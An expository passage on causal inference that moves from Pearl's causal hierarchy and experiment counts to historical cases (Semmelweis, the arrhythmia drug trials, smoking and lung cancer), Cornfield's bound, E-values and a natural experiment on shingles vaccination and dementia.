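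Ranges also arise when the graph is uncertain. In the sleep survey, a researcher who knows only the equivalence class can calculate the effect of sleep on headaches under each of its three graphs. The effect is zero in two of them, and in X → Z → Y it equals the whole observed difference in headaches between poor and good sleepers, so the true effect is one of these two values.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

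Each of these results relies on something besides the data: a graph, an order in time, or an assumption about how doctors choose. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which explains why such additions are needed. The theorem concerns the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. The hierarchy "collapses" for a given structural causal model if the complete facts at one level determine all the facts at the level above. The theorem states that the models for which this happens have measure zero among all structural causal models, so a model picked at random would have probability zero of being one of them.

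The step from seeing to doing can be illustrated with a complete record of barometer readings and storms, but no record of air pressure. This data fits two models equally well, one in which the falling needle causes the storm and one in which an unrecorded factor causes both. The models make different predictions about what happens if somebody pushes the needle down. Ruth's aspirin illustrates the step from doing to imagining, because the recovery rates in a trial, however large, did not settle how probable it was that the tablet caused her recovery.

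Some causal questions can still be answered despite the theorem, because it concerns all the answers at a level taken together and assumes no knowledge beyond the lower-level data. A graph supplies some of the missing knowledge, since each absent arrow is a claim that intervening on one variable would not directly change another. The kidney-stone formula can compute an interventional answer from observational data only because the graph already includes assumptions about interventions.

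There are exceptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, point out that in a finite model with no randomness, experiments settle the counterfactuals too, since the same setting always leads to the same result. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a case where all three levels give the same probabilities, though their questions still differ in meaning. Because of how a language model generates text, the probabilities for what it *might* have written after a different prompt are the same as those for what it writes when it receives that prompt. This resembles the version of Ruth's evening in which pure chance is drawn afresh.

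### How many experiments are enough

Observation can leave some arrows undirected. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to direct them all among N variables. The result assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how cases enter the sample. It also assumes faithfulness, and that each experiment reveals the true independences without sampling error.

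The argument considers the variables in pairs. An experiment that randomises only one variable of a pair shows whether that variable directly causes the other. It cannot show whether the other directly causes it, because randomising a variable cuts it off from its causes. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether one directly causes the other but may not show which is the cause, and an experiment that randomises both shows nothing about the pair. Each pair therefore needs one experiment that randomises only one of its variables, and a second that randomises either only the other variable or neither.

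With eight variables, four experiments are enough. The first randomises variables 5, 6, 7 and 8, the second 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the third 2, 4, 6 and 8. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one and not the other. But all three randomise variable 8, so they cannot reveal an arrow into it. The fourth "experiment" only observes all eight variables, which shows which pairs are joined by an arrow.

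The number of experiments needed rises if the experimenter can randomise only a few variables at once. With a limit of k variables per experiment, where k is less than half the total number of variables N, the worst case requires (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k experiments.

| Variables randomised at once | Formula | N = 8 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | N − 1 | 7 | 999 |
| At most two | 3N/4 − 1 | 5 | 749 |
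| Any number | log₂ N, rounded down, + 1 | 4 | 10 |

These are worst cases, which occur when every pair of variables has an arrow and the experimenter is unlucky in the order she chooses. Sparser graphs or prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments. Randomising many variables together still saves a great many experiments when N is large, which matters in fields such as genetics, where researchers can suppress several genes in one experiment. The saving in cost may be smaller, because the formulas count only experiments and not the patients, cells or measurements that each one needs.

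Hidden common causes make the task harder, because the same patterns of independence no longer show that an arrow is absent. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, for N variables with hidden common causes, N experiments on single variables would always be enough, as would 2 log₂ N experiments on several variables at once. For eight variables, that would be eight experiments of the first kind or six of the second.

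## Scientific theory and mechanism as evidence

The experimenter in these proofs starts with no knowledge of how her variables work. An electrician, however, can calculate how a new resistor will change the current in a circuit before she fits it, even if nobody has ever built that circuit.

### What more resistance does to a circuit

Ohm's law states that the voltage V across a piece of metal equals the current I through it times its resistance R. If a battery supplies 12 volts to a 4-ohm resistor, the current is 3 amperes. Swapping in a 6-ohm resistor gives

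I = V/R = 12/6 = 2 amperes.

A resistor gives off heat at a rate of V²/R, so the swap also cuts the heat from 36 watts to 24.

These are causal claims, since they describe what would happen if someone changed the resistance from outside. But they don't follow from Ohm's law alone, because some power supplies hold the current constant instead of the voltage. With a supply fixed at 3 amperes, the 6-ohm resistor would still carry 3 amperes, the voltage would rise to 18 volts, and the heat would rise from 36 watts to 54 instead of falling. Ohm's law holds in both circuits, so to predict the heat, the electrician must also know which quantity the supply keeps fixed.

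The rest of the derivation comes from earlier experiments. Georg Ohm found in the 1820s that current is proportional to voltage in metals, and other people measured this resistor and tested the battery. Each result is reliable only within the range tested. Batteries have a little resistance of their own, perhaps 0.05 ohms, which hardly matters next to 4 ohms. But if a stray wire of 0.01 ohms connects the terminals, the simple formula predicts 1,200 amperes, while including the battery's resistance gives 200.

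The electrician also assumes that nothing outside the circuit interferes. Russell (1913) pointed out in *On the Notion of Cause* that nobody can prove in advance that a system is isolated in this way. We infer it when laws stated only in terms of that system keep working.

### Russell's case against causes

Russell argued mainly against the idea that science looks for causes. He thought advanced physics had no use for the notion of cause, and called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age".

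His example was gravitation. Given the positions and velocities of the sun and planets at one instant, the equations fix their positions at every other instant, earlier or later. An astronomer can calculate last century's eclipses as easily as next century's. The future therefore determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future, and nothing in the equations identifies one state as the cause and another as the effect.

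He also attacked the maxim "same cause, same effect". A man puts a penny in a ticket machine, but an earthquake wrecks the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone does not guarantee the ticket. We could add to the cause the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. But the more completely we describe the cause, the less likely it is to recur, and a law about something that happens only once does not help us predict anything.

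This second argument works against the idea that a cause guarantees its effect by itself. It barely affects Mackie's account, in which a cause is only one part of a sufficient set. Russell himself accepted rough regularities as useful in daily life and in young sciences. He would say, for example, that striking a match causes it to light, even though damp matches fail.

The argument from gravitation is harder to answer, but it applies best to the universe as a whole. An intervention comes from outside a system, which is possible for a circuit or a patient but not for the universe. Russell later became more tolerant of causal language in science, according to *Causal eliminativism*, an entry in the PhilPapers index of philosophical research. His present-day followers, the neo-Russellians, hold that causation exists but is not part of fundamental physics.

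### Cartwright's insurance policy

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with Russell that causal laws cannot be derived from laws of association, but argued that we need them. Whether a strategy works is a matter of fact, and a correlation between the strategy and the goal does not settle it. TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, wrote to her that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of ordinary commercial insurers, but that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she bought a policy. In another of her examples, French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not.

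An obvious response is to compare cases that are alike in the other causes of the goal. Cartwright's own test of a strategy does this by holding those causes constant and averaging over them, much as the back-door formula does, so it too depends on knowing what they are.

She illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university rejected a larger share of women than of men. Within most of the 85 departments, the difference disappeared or favoured women, because women tended to apply to departments that turned most people away. This counted as a defence against the charge of discrimination. If the difference had disappeared only after grouping applicants by roller-skating ability, the arithmetic could have been identical, but nobody would have accepted it as a defence, because skating ability, unlike choice of department, does not cause rejection.

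I-V-R equations and admissions tables therefore have the same gap, and anyone who wants to act on them must fill it. Cartwright also concluded that causal laws must be a basic feature of the world, which is less clear. *Humean Effective Strategies* (Hoefer, 2003) defends a view closer to Hume's against hers. One can also accept her point about strategies and still agree with Russell about the equations of gravitation.

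### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed the first and midwives the second, and far more mothers died of childbed fever in the first. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, tested several explanations. He had women give birth on their sides, as in the second clinic, and asked the priest who attended the dying not to ring his bell. In March 1847 a colleague, Jacob Kolletschka, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers'. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room to the women they examined. In mid-May he had the doctors start washing their hands in chlorine.

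Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the mortality in the first clinic from his records.

| Period | Women | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing begins) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
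| June 1847 to February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The fall in the second row came before any handwashing, which seems to count against the theory. Semmelweis answered that another doctor had held his post in those months, and that this doctor and his students seldom went to autopsies. Semmelweis, who performed many autopsies, returned in late March, and deaths rose sharply. If he was right, the exposure had stopped and then resumed, and deaths had fallen and risen with it.

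The records have defects. Healthier women managed to avoid the first clinic because of its reputation, which confounds comparisons between the clinics. Before the handwashing, the first clinic also sent many sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it. Semmelweis wrote that these transfers stopped in June 1847. Stang and colleagues calculate that, for continued transfers to have hidden an unchanged death rate in 1848, another 360 women would have had to die elsewhere. This is hard to believe, since it is eight times the 45 deaths that the clinic recorded.

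Semmelweis's contemporaries had much less evidence. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, explain that the first published results covered only the last seven months of 1847, when mortality was 3.0%. The reported figure for the previous five months was 5.6%, but the correct figure was about 7.8%. The error probably arose because 312 births in February were written as 912. Semmelweis did not publish the much better results for 1848 until 1861. Since monthly mortality had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in 1841 alone, his superior, Johann Klein, could attribute the improvement to natural variation.

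The proposed mechanism was also an obstacle. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. Most doctors blamed epidemics on conditions in the atmosphere, and childbed fever did peak in winter. Semmelweis attributed the winter peak to the students' schedule, since they practised on corpses before the afternoon ward round in winter and after it in summer.

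Doctors did not reject Semmelweis's work as completely as the usual story suggests. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an 1852 notice in a medical journal, called his evidence "overwhelming", and many clinicians who rejected his theory adopted the handwashing. Lynøe and colleagues suspect that his results would have been better received if he had presented the procedure without any hypothesis about why it worked.

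### Drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

In the 1980s, heart specialists had a persuasive mechanism for why suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack should prevent deaths, but no good data on whether it improved survival. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, which then produces extra beats. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that soon kills unless the patient receives an electric shock. Patients with many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely, believing they would save lives.

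The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on all 2,309 recruits. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats subsided entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo so that no confounder could influence the choice. This design favoured the theory, because the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient compared.

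The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but ended that trial early too because too many patients died in the first two weeks of treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

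The extra beats had served as a surrogate outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a substitute for directly measuring how patients feel, function or survive, one that researchers expect to predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the exact definition. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. Some are trustworthy, such as blood pressure, since trials of many different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes.

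A causal graph shows two ways a surrogate can mislead. First, heart damage might cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths. Second, the drug might also affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. There must have been such a route here, unless extra beats somehow protect people. The investigators still could not identify it when they published their final analysis.

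Surrogates can even make a harmful drug look beneficial. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of lorcainide, another drug of this type, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients still available in the drug group had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 in the placebo group, and the investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia. But nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The arrhythmia comparison excluded the patients who had died, who might have been the ones the drug harmed most.

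### Does a causal claim need both?

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, since a correlation may be due to a confounder and a real mechanism may be outweighed by another that works in the opposite direction. By this standard, the case for encainide was incomplete before the trial, because nobody had shown that patients who took it lived longer. The American drug regulator, the FDA, similarly requires a "validated" surrogate to have both a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

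The philosopher Jeremy Howick concluded instead from the arrhythmia drugs that doctors should trust trials and can do without evidence of mechanisms. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, describes a reply by Bennett Holman, who argues that the evidence for the mechanism in this case was never as good as it seemed. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference that endorsed suppression as a sufficient test of the drugs, but its chairman had company support and prevented critical discussion. On Holman's account, the case shows a failure to examine a mechanism, so it is weak evidence against using mechanisms at all.

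Treatments that worked long before anyone could explain them give Howick's position better support. People took aspirin for seven decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. James Lind reported in 1753 that he had tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, two men per treatment, and that only citrus fruit cured the disease. If two of the twelve were going to recover anyway, the chance that they would be the two given citrus was 1 in 66. Vitamin C was unknown until the twentieth century, and many sailors would have died if the navy had waited for its discovery before using citrus.

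Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is. A large, well-run randomised trial can provide this evidence by itself, because it makes confounding and chance unlikely, and the best remaining explanation is that the treatment does something to the patient. This answers the objection, but it also means that every good trial satisfies the thesis automatically, so doctors no longer have to look for further evidence to satisfy it.

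Theory and mechanism still carry some weight as evidence where trials are small, flawed or impossible. If a small trial favours a remedy so diluted that no molecule of the original substance remains, chemistry is a reason to doubt the trial. But it is hard to tell a mechanism that science rules out from one that is merely unfamiliar. Semmelweis had the findings from Kolletschka's autopsy, and in 1849 he put matter from women with childbed fever into nine rabbits, seven of which developed similar damage. The results of a second series of experiments were less clear. The autopsy and the experiments were evidence of a mechanism, even though it did not fit what most doctors believed about epidemics.

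Knowing something about the mechanism also helps people decide what to do in a new situation. In October 1847, when handwashing was already required, the staff examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then examined other patients, who caught the fever and died. The doctors had washed when they entered the clinic but not between patients. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from a living body could be as deadly as matter from a corpse, and told them to wash after every examination.

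## Observation and natural experiments

Semmelweis ordered the doctors on his ward to wash their hands and then counted the deaths. Researchers who suspected that tobacco caused lung cancer could not make people smoke for thirty years, so they had to compare people who had already chosen to smoke with people who had not.

### Two non-smokers in 649

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise, but probably not all, since deaths rose as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. The main suspected causes were tobacco and air polluted by car exhausts, tarred roads and coal fires. A few small studies had already linked the disease to tobacco. In Germany in 1939, F. H. Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men.

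The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill carried out a much larger comparison in London, reported in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). Twenty hospitals told them of patients with cancer, and interviewers asked each patient for a detailed smoking history. For every patient with lung cancer, the interviewer also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. This is a case-control study, which starts from people who have the disease and looks back for its causes. The results for the 649 pairs of men were as follows.

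| Cigarettes a day, or equivalent | Men with lung cancer | Men without cancer | Cancer patients per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 0.07 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 0.6 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 0.9 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 1.0 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 1.9 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 2.5 |

Almost every man of that generation had smoked, so the evidence comes from the few who hadn't. If smoking and lung cancer were unrelated, a split as uneven as 2 to 27 would occur less than once in a million such studies. The last column also rises at every step.

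The table gives an odds ratio of (647 × 27)/(2 × 622), or about 14. It doesn't give the risk of lung cancer, because Doll and Hill decided how many controls to interview. But the American statistician Jerome Cornfield showed in the 1950s that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when a disease is rare. The estimate of 14 is rough, since two more non-smokers among the cancer patients would have halved it.

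Doll and Hill looked for ways the comparison could have gone wrong. The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. Lung cancer patients might also have exaggerated their smoking because they had a chest disease, but patients with other chest diseases reported no more smoking than anyone else.

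Doll and Hill then considered what could explain the association. The men had taken up smoking long before they fell ill, so the cancer had not caused the habit. Doll and Hill could not think of a common cause that would lead a man first to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, to develop lung cancer. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease. However, 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the other smokers, which did not fit this conclusion.

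*When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that Doll was surprised at the "great reluctance" of doctors and scientists to accept this conclusion. He and Hill then began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and waits to see who falls ill. In 1951 they asked British doctors about their smoking, and they followed 40,701 of them. Over the first four and a half years, the yearly death rate from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Faulty memories and prejudiced interviewers could not explain these differences, because the doctors had answered before anyone knew who would die. *The case against the cigarette* describes an American study of 187,783 men, in which the rates were 12.8 for men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 for men who had. Men who had given up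 had a lower rate than those who still smoked.

### Fisher's gene

A cohort study can still be confounded. R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and heavy smoker who had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment, was the best-known critic of the smoking studies. In a 1957 letter, he named two explanations that the studies had not excluded. Early, unnoticed disease might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or smoking and lung cancer might share a genetic cause, which is the unmeasured confounder in the front-door example.

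Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he compared the habits of German male twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. Critics replied that identical twins copy each other more. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), Fisher answered with data on British female twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Among identical twins, 23 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth had similar smoking habits, about the same share as the pairs brought up together (21 of 26). He also mocked the inhaling result, writing that anyone who believed cigarettes caused lung cancer should also believe that inhaling the smoke protected against it.

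The twin data are reasonable evidence that genes influence smoking. Fisher also needed to show that the same genes influence lung cancer, but he had no data on this. A population's genes change very little in 25 years, so they could not explain why lung cancer deaths had risen fifteenfold, although he could have attributed the rise to something else.

### Cornfield's reply

In 1959 Cornfield and five colleagues asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some factor, such as a gene, causes all the extra cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let r₁ be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and r₀ the risk for everyone else. Then the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

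RR = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)].

If nobody without the factor ever got lung cancer, r₀ would be zero and the ratio would be exactly p₁/p₀. If r₀ is above zero, it adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of the fraction, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The risk ratio can therefore never exceed p₁/p₀, so

p₁/p₀ ≥ RR.

To explain a ninefold risk, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A gene that 12% of non-smokers carry cannot explain it, because 108% of smokers would have to carry the gene. The factor must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold, since smokers' risk cannot be higher than r₁ and non-smokers' risk cannot be lower than r₀.

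Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, according to the epidemiologist Marcel Zwahlen. The gene would therefore have to be 60 times as common among heavy smokers, which is possible only if fewer than one non-smoker in 60 carries it. It would also have to be rarer among people who had given up smoking, since their risk was lower. Cornfield and his colleagues wrote that no such agent "has been found or suggested". Fisher never replied to their argument, according to the statistician Milo Schield.

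The inequality turned a vague possibility into a specific claim that Fisher's supporters would have to defend, though it did not prove that the gene doesn't exist. Later research went against that claim. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013), experiments on animals showed that smoke could cause cancer. Twin studies and direct measurements of genes then found that genetic differences contribute too little to lung cancer to explain its correlation with smoking.

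### The E-value

Cornfield's bound is generous to the sceptic. A factor that is exactly nine times as common among smokers can explain a ninefold risk only if nobody without it ever gets lung cancer. For any less powerful factor, the imbalance between smokers and non-smokers has to be larger. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved how the two strengths combine. Let a be the largest ratio by which exposed and unexposed people differ in how common any level of the confounder is, and let b be the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome. Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

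B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The confounder can take any number of values, and it can stand for several hidden factors at once. To explain away an observed risk ratio completely, B must be at least as large as RR. Setting a and b both equal to E gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and the relevant solution of this equation is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named this number the E-value. For RR = 9 it is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor with equally strong links to smoking and to lung cancer would need a ratio of at least 17.5 for each. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. A factor that multiplied the risk of cancer by 100 would have to be 9.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. As the factor's effect on cancer grows without limit, this second ratio falls towards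 9, which is Cornfield's bound.

Most associations are much weaker than this. In one study that VanderWeele and Ding discuss, babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for income and education but not for whether the mother smoked. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate of 3.9, and 3.0 for 1.8, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. To account for the whole difference, smoking would have to be much more common among the mothers who used formula and greatly increase babies' risk of dying from these infections.

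In another result, childhood leukaemia was 20% less common among breastfed children. For a risk ratio below 1, the formula uses its inverse, here 1/0.80 = 1.25, which gives an E-value of only 1.8. The association was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it was probably not due to chance, but a modest confounder could explain all of it. A larger sample would make the association more certain but would not remove any confounding.

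An E-value is a threshold and does not give the probability that a confounder of the required strength exists, as *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out. Someone who knows the subject has to judge that, and the answer depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tests language models in this role by asking them to suggest plausible confounders. The E-value also ignores sources of error other than confounding, such as bad measurements or a biased choice of patients. A small risk ratio does not show that an association is confounded. Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist whose commentary Schield quotes, objected to the rule of thumb that only risk ratios above 3 deserve belief, because Cornfield and his colleagues never claimed this.

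### Hill's nine considerations

In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, Hill gave an address titled *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?* He listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The right-hand column applies them to smoking.

| Consideration | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
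|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | About tenfold, and more for heavy smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | British and American studies of both designs agreed |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to this disease and few others? | Doll and Hill thought so in 1950, wrongly |
| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | The habit began decades before the disease |
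| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Risk rose with the number of cigarettes |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Tobacco tar caused tumours on the skin of mice |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know about the disease? | Men smoked more than women and had more lung cancer |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Risk was lower in people who had stopped |
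| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Soot caused cancer in chimney sweeps |

Later writers often call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill refused to lay down rules. He said that none of the nine could give indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and he required none of them. He wanted to know whether anything else explained the facts equally well or better.

Smoking shows why he was cautious. Doll and Hill had found no association with other chest diseases or with cancers elsewhere in the body, mainly the stomach and bowel, and took this as a sign that the effect was specific. Smoking turned out to cause heart disease, bronchitis and many other cancers, so strictly requiring specificity would have counted against a true conclusion. Plausibility depends on what biologists know at the time, as Semmelweis found. A confounder can produce a strong, consistent association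 with a smooth gradient. Only temporality is close to a strict requirement, since an effect cannot come before its cause, though it can be hard to tell when a disease began.

Hill also thought the evidence people need depends on what they intend to do. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on fairly slight evidence, because little would be lost if the suspicion was wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food they enjoyed.

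### A birthday in Wales

Cornfield's argument helps most when the effect is large, and few effects are as large as that of smoking on lung cancer. Several studies had found less dementia among people vaccinated against shingles, a painful rash caused by the chickenpox virus reactivating after years dormant in the nerves. But people who accept vaccines tend to differ from those who don't in diet, exercise and attention to their health, which medical records seldom describe. If vaccinated people had 20% less dementia, the E-value would be 1.8, as in the leukaemia example, and a confounder of that strength is plausible.

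A natural experiment avoids this problem because a rule or an accident decides who receives a treatment, almost as if by chance. Wales created one when it introduced the shingles vaccine Zostavax on 1 September 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, whereas anyone born earlier was too old and never became eligible. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 282,541 older people who did not have dementia when the programme began. Only 0.01% of those born a week too early ever received the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. Being born a week later should not make people more health-conscious, so the two groups should have been alike in everything except their access to the vaccine.

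Few people are born in any single week, so the researchers also had to use births further from the date. Dementia becomes more common with age, which means that a simple comparison of everyone older with everyone younger would favour the vaccine even if it did nothing. Eyting and colleagues dealt with this by regression discontinuity, a method that fits one line to the people on each side of a cut-off and measures the gap between the lines where they meet it. The equation is

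Y = α + β₁D + β₂W + β₃DW + error,

where Y is 1 if the person developed dementia and 0 otherwise, D is 1 if the person was eligible, and W is the week of birth counted from the cut-off. The terms β₂ and β₃ allow the risk to change gradually with age, at a different rate on each side. At the cut-off W is zero, so β₁ is the sudden change that eligibility produced. People born close to the date count for more in the calculation than people born further away.

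Over seven years, eligibility lowered the probability of a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.7).

### From eligibility to the vaccine

That figure understates the vaccine's benefit to those who receive it, because more than half of the eligible people never had it. To correct for this, we can treat eligibility as an instrument, something that changes who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Comparing the vaccinated with the unvaccinated among the eligible would bring back health-consciousness as a confounder.

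Take 1,000 people born close to the date. About 472 of them would have the vaccine if eligible and not otherwise, and economists call them compliers. The other 528 would go without it either way. Eligibility makes no difference to whether these 528 are vaccinated, so if it affects dementia only through the vaccine, every case it prevents must be among the 472. The average effect of the vaccine on compliers is therefore

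(effect of eligibility on dementia) / (effect of eligibility on vaccination).

Dividing 1.3 by 0.472 gives about 2.8 percentage points, while the published estimate is 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), a relative reduction of 20%. They differ because Eyting and colleagues chose the width of the window around the cut-off separately for each analysis, using 134 weeks on each side for the effect of eligibility and 91 for the effect of the vaccine.

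This reasoning requires four assumptions. Eligibility must change how many people get the vaccine, as it clearly did. Nothing else that affects dementia can change abruptly at the same date of birth. Eligibility must not affect dementia by another route, for example by bringing people to a doctor who then treats their blood pressure. And there must be no "defiers", people who would get the vaccine only if they were *not* eligible. If these assumptions hold, the result applies to compliers aged about 79 or 80, and may not hold for younger people or for those who refuse vaccines.

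The researchers cannot prove that nothing else changed on that date, but they looked for signs of it in several places:

- Before the programme began, people on either side of the date had similar rates of common diseases, flu vaccination and statin use.
- A school system that sorts children by September birthdays could have given the two groups different educations. Census data showed no jump in qualifications at the cut-off.
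- The same analysis with 2 September in other birth years found no effect on dementia.
- Eligibility had almost no effect on other common diseases. The exception was rheumatological disease, and one exception among so many tests is not surprising.
- The method reproduced a known result. It found that the vaccine reduced shingles by 37%, similar to the effect in clinical trials.

A second analysis compared the jump in 1933 with any jumps at the same date in earlier birth years, so it would still have been valid if 2 September birthdays mattered every year. The estimated effect was 3.1 points.

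Another possible explanation is that shingles sends people to the doctor, who then notices their dementia, so that preventing shingles would only prevent diagnoses. But the vaccine reduced the share of people with shingles by 2.3 percentage points and the share with dementia by about 3.5. Even if every prevented case of shingles would have led to a dementia diagnosis, this would account for at most 2.3 points of the reduction in dementia. The effect was also similar among people who already saw their doctor every year.

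### Other countries and other stages of the disease

England used almost the same rule as Wales. *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination on the occurrence of deaths* (Michalik, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined death certificates for a population of 5.1 million people in the two countries. Over nine years, eligibility reduced the share who died of dementia by 0.38 percentage points (0.08 to 0.68), or about one in twenty dementia deaths. Death certificates are a different kind of record, but the study relies on the same date-of-birth cutoff, so anything else that happened to people born after 1 September 1933 could have distorted both results.

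Australia provides a more independent test, because its cut-off birth date was 2 November 1936. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* (Pomirchy, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) used records from 65 general practices. Eligibility raised vaccination by 16.4 percentage points and lowered new dementia diagnoses by 1.8 points (0.4 to 3.3) over 7.4 years. Again, there was no effect on other common diseases, or at 2 November in neighbouring birth years.

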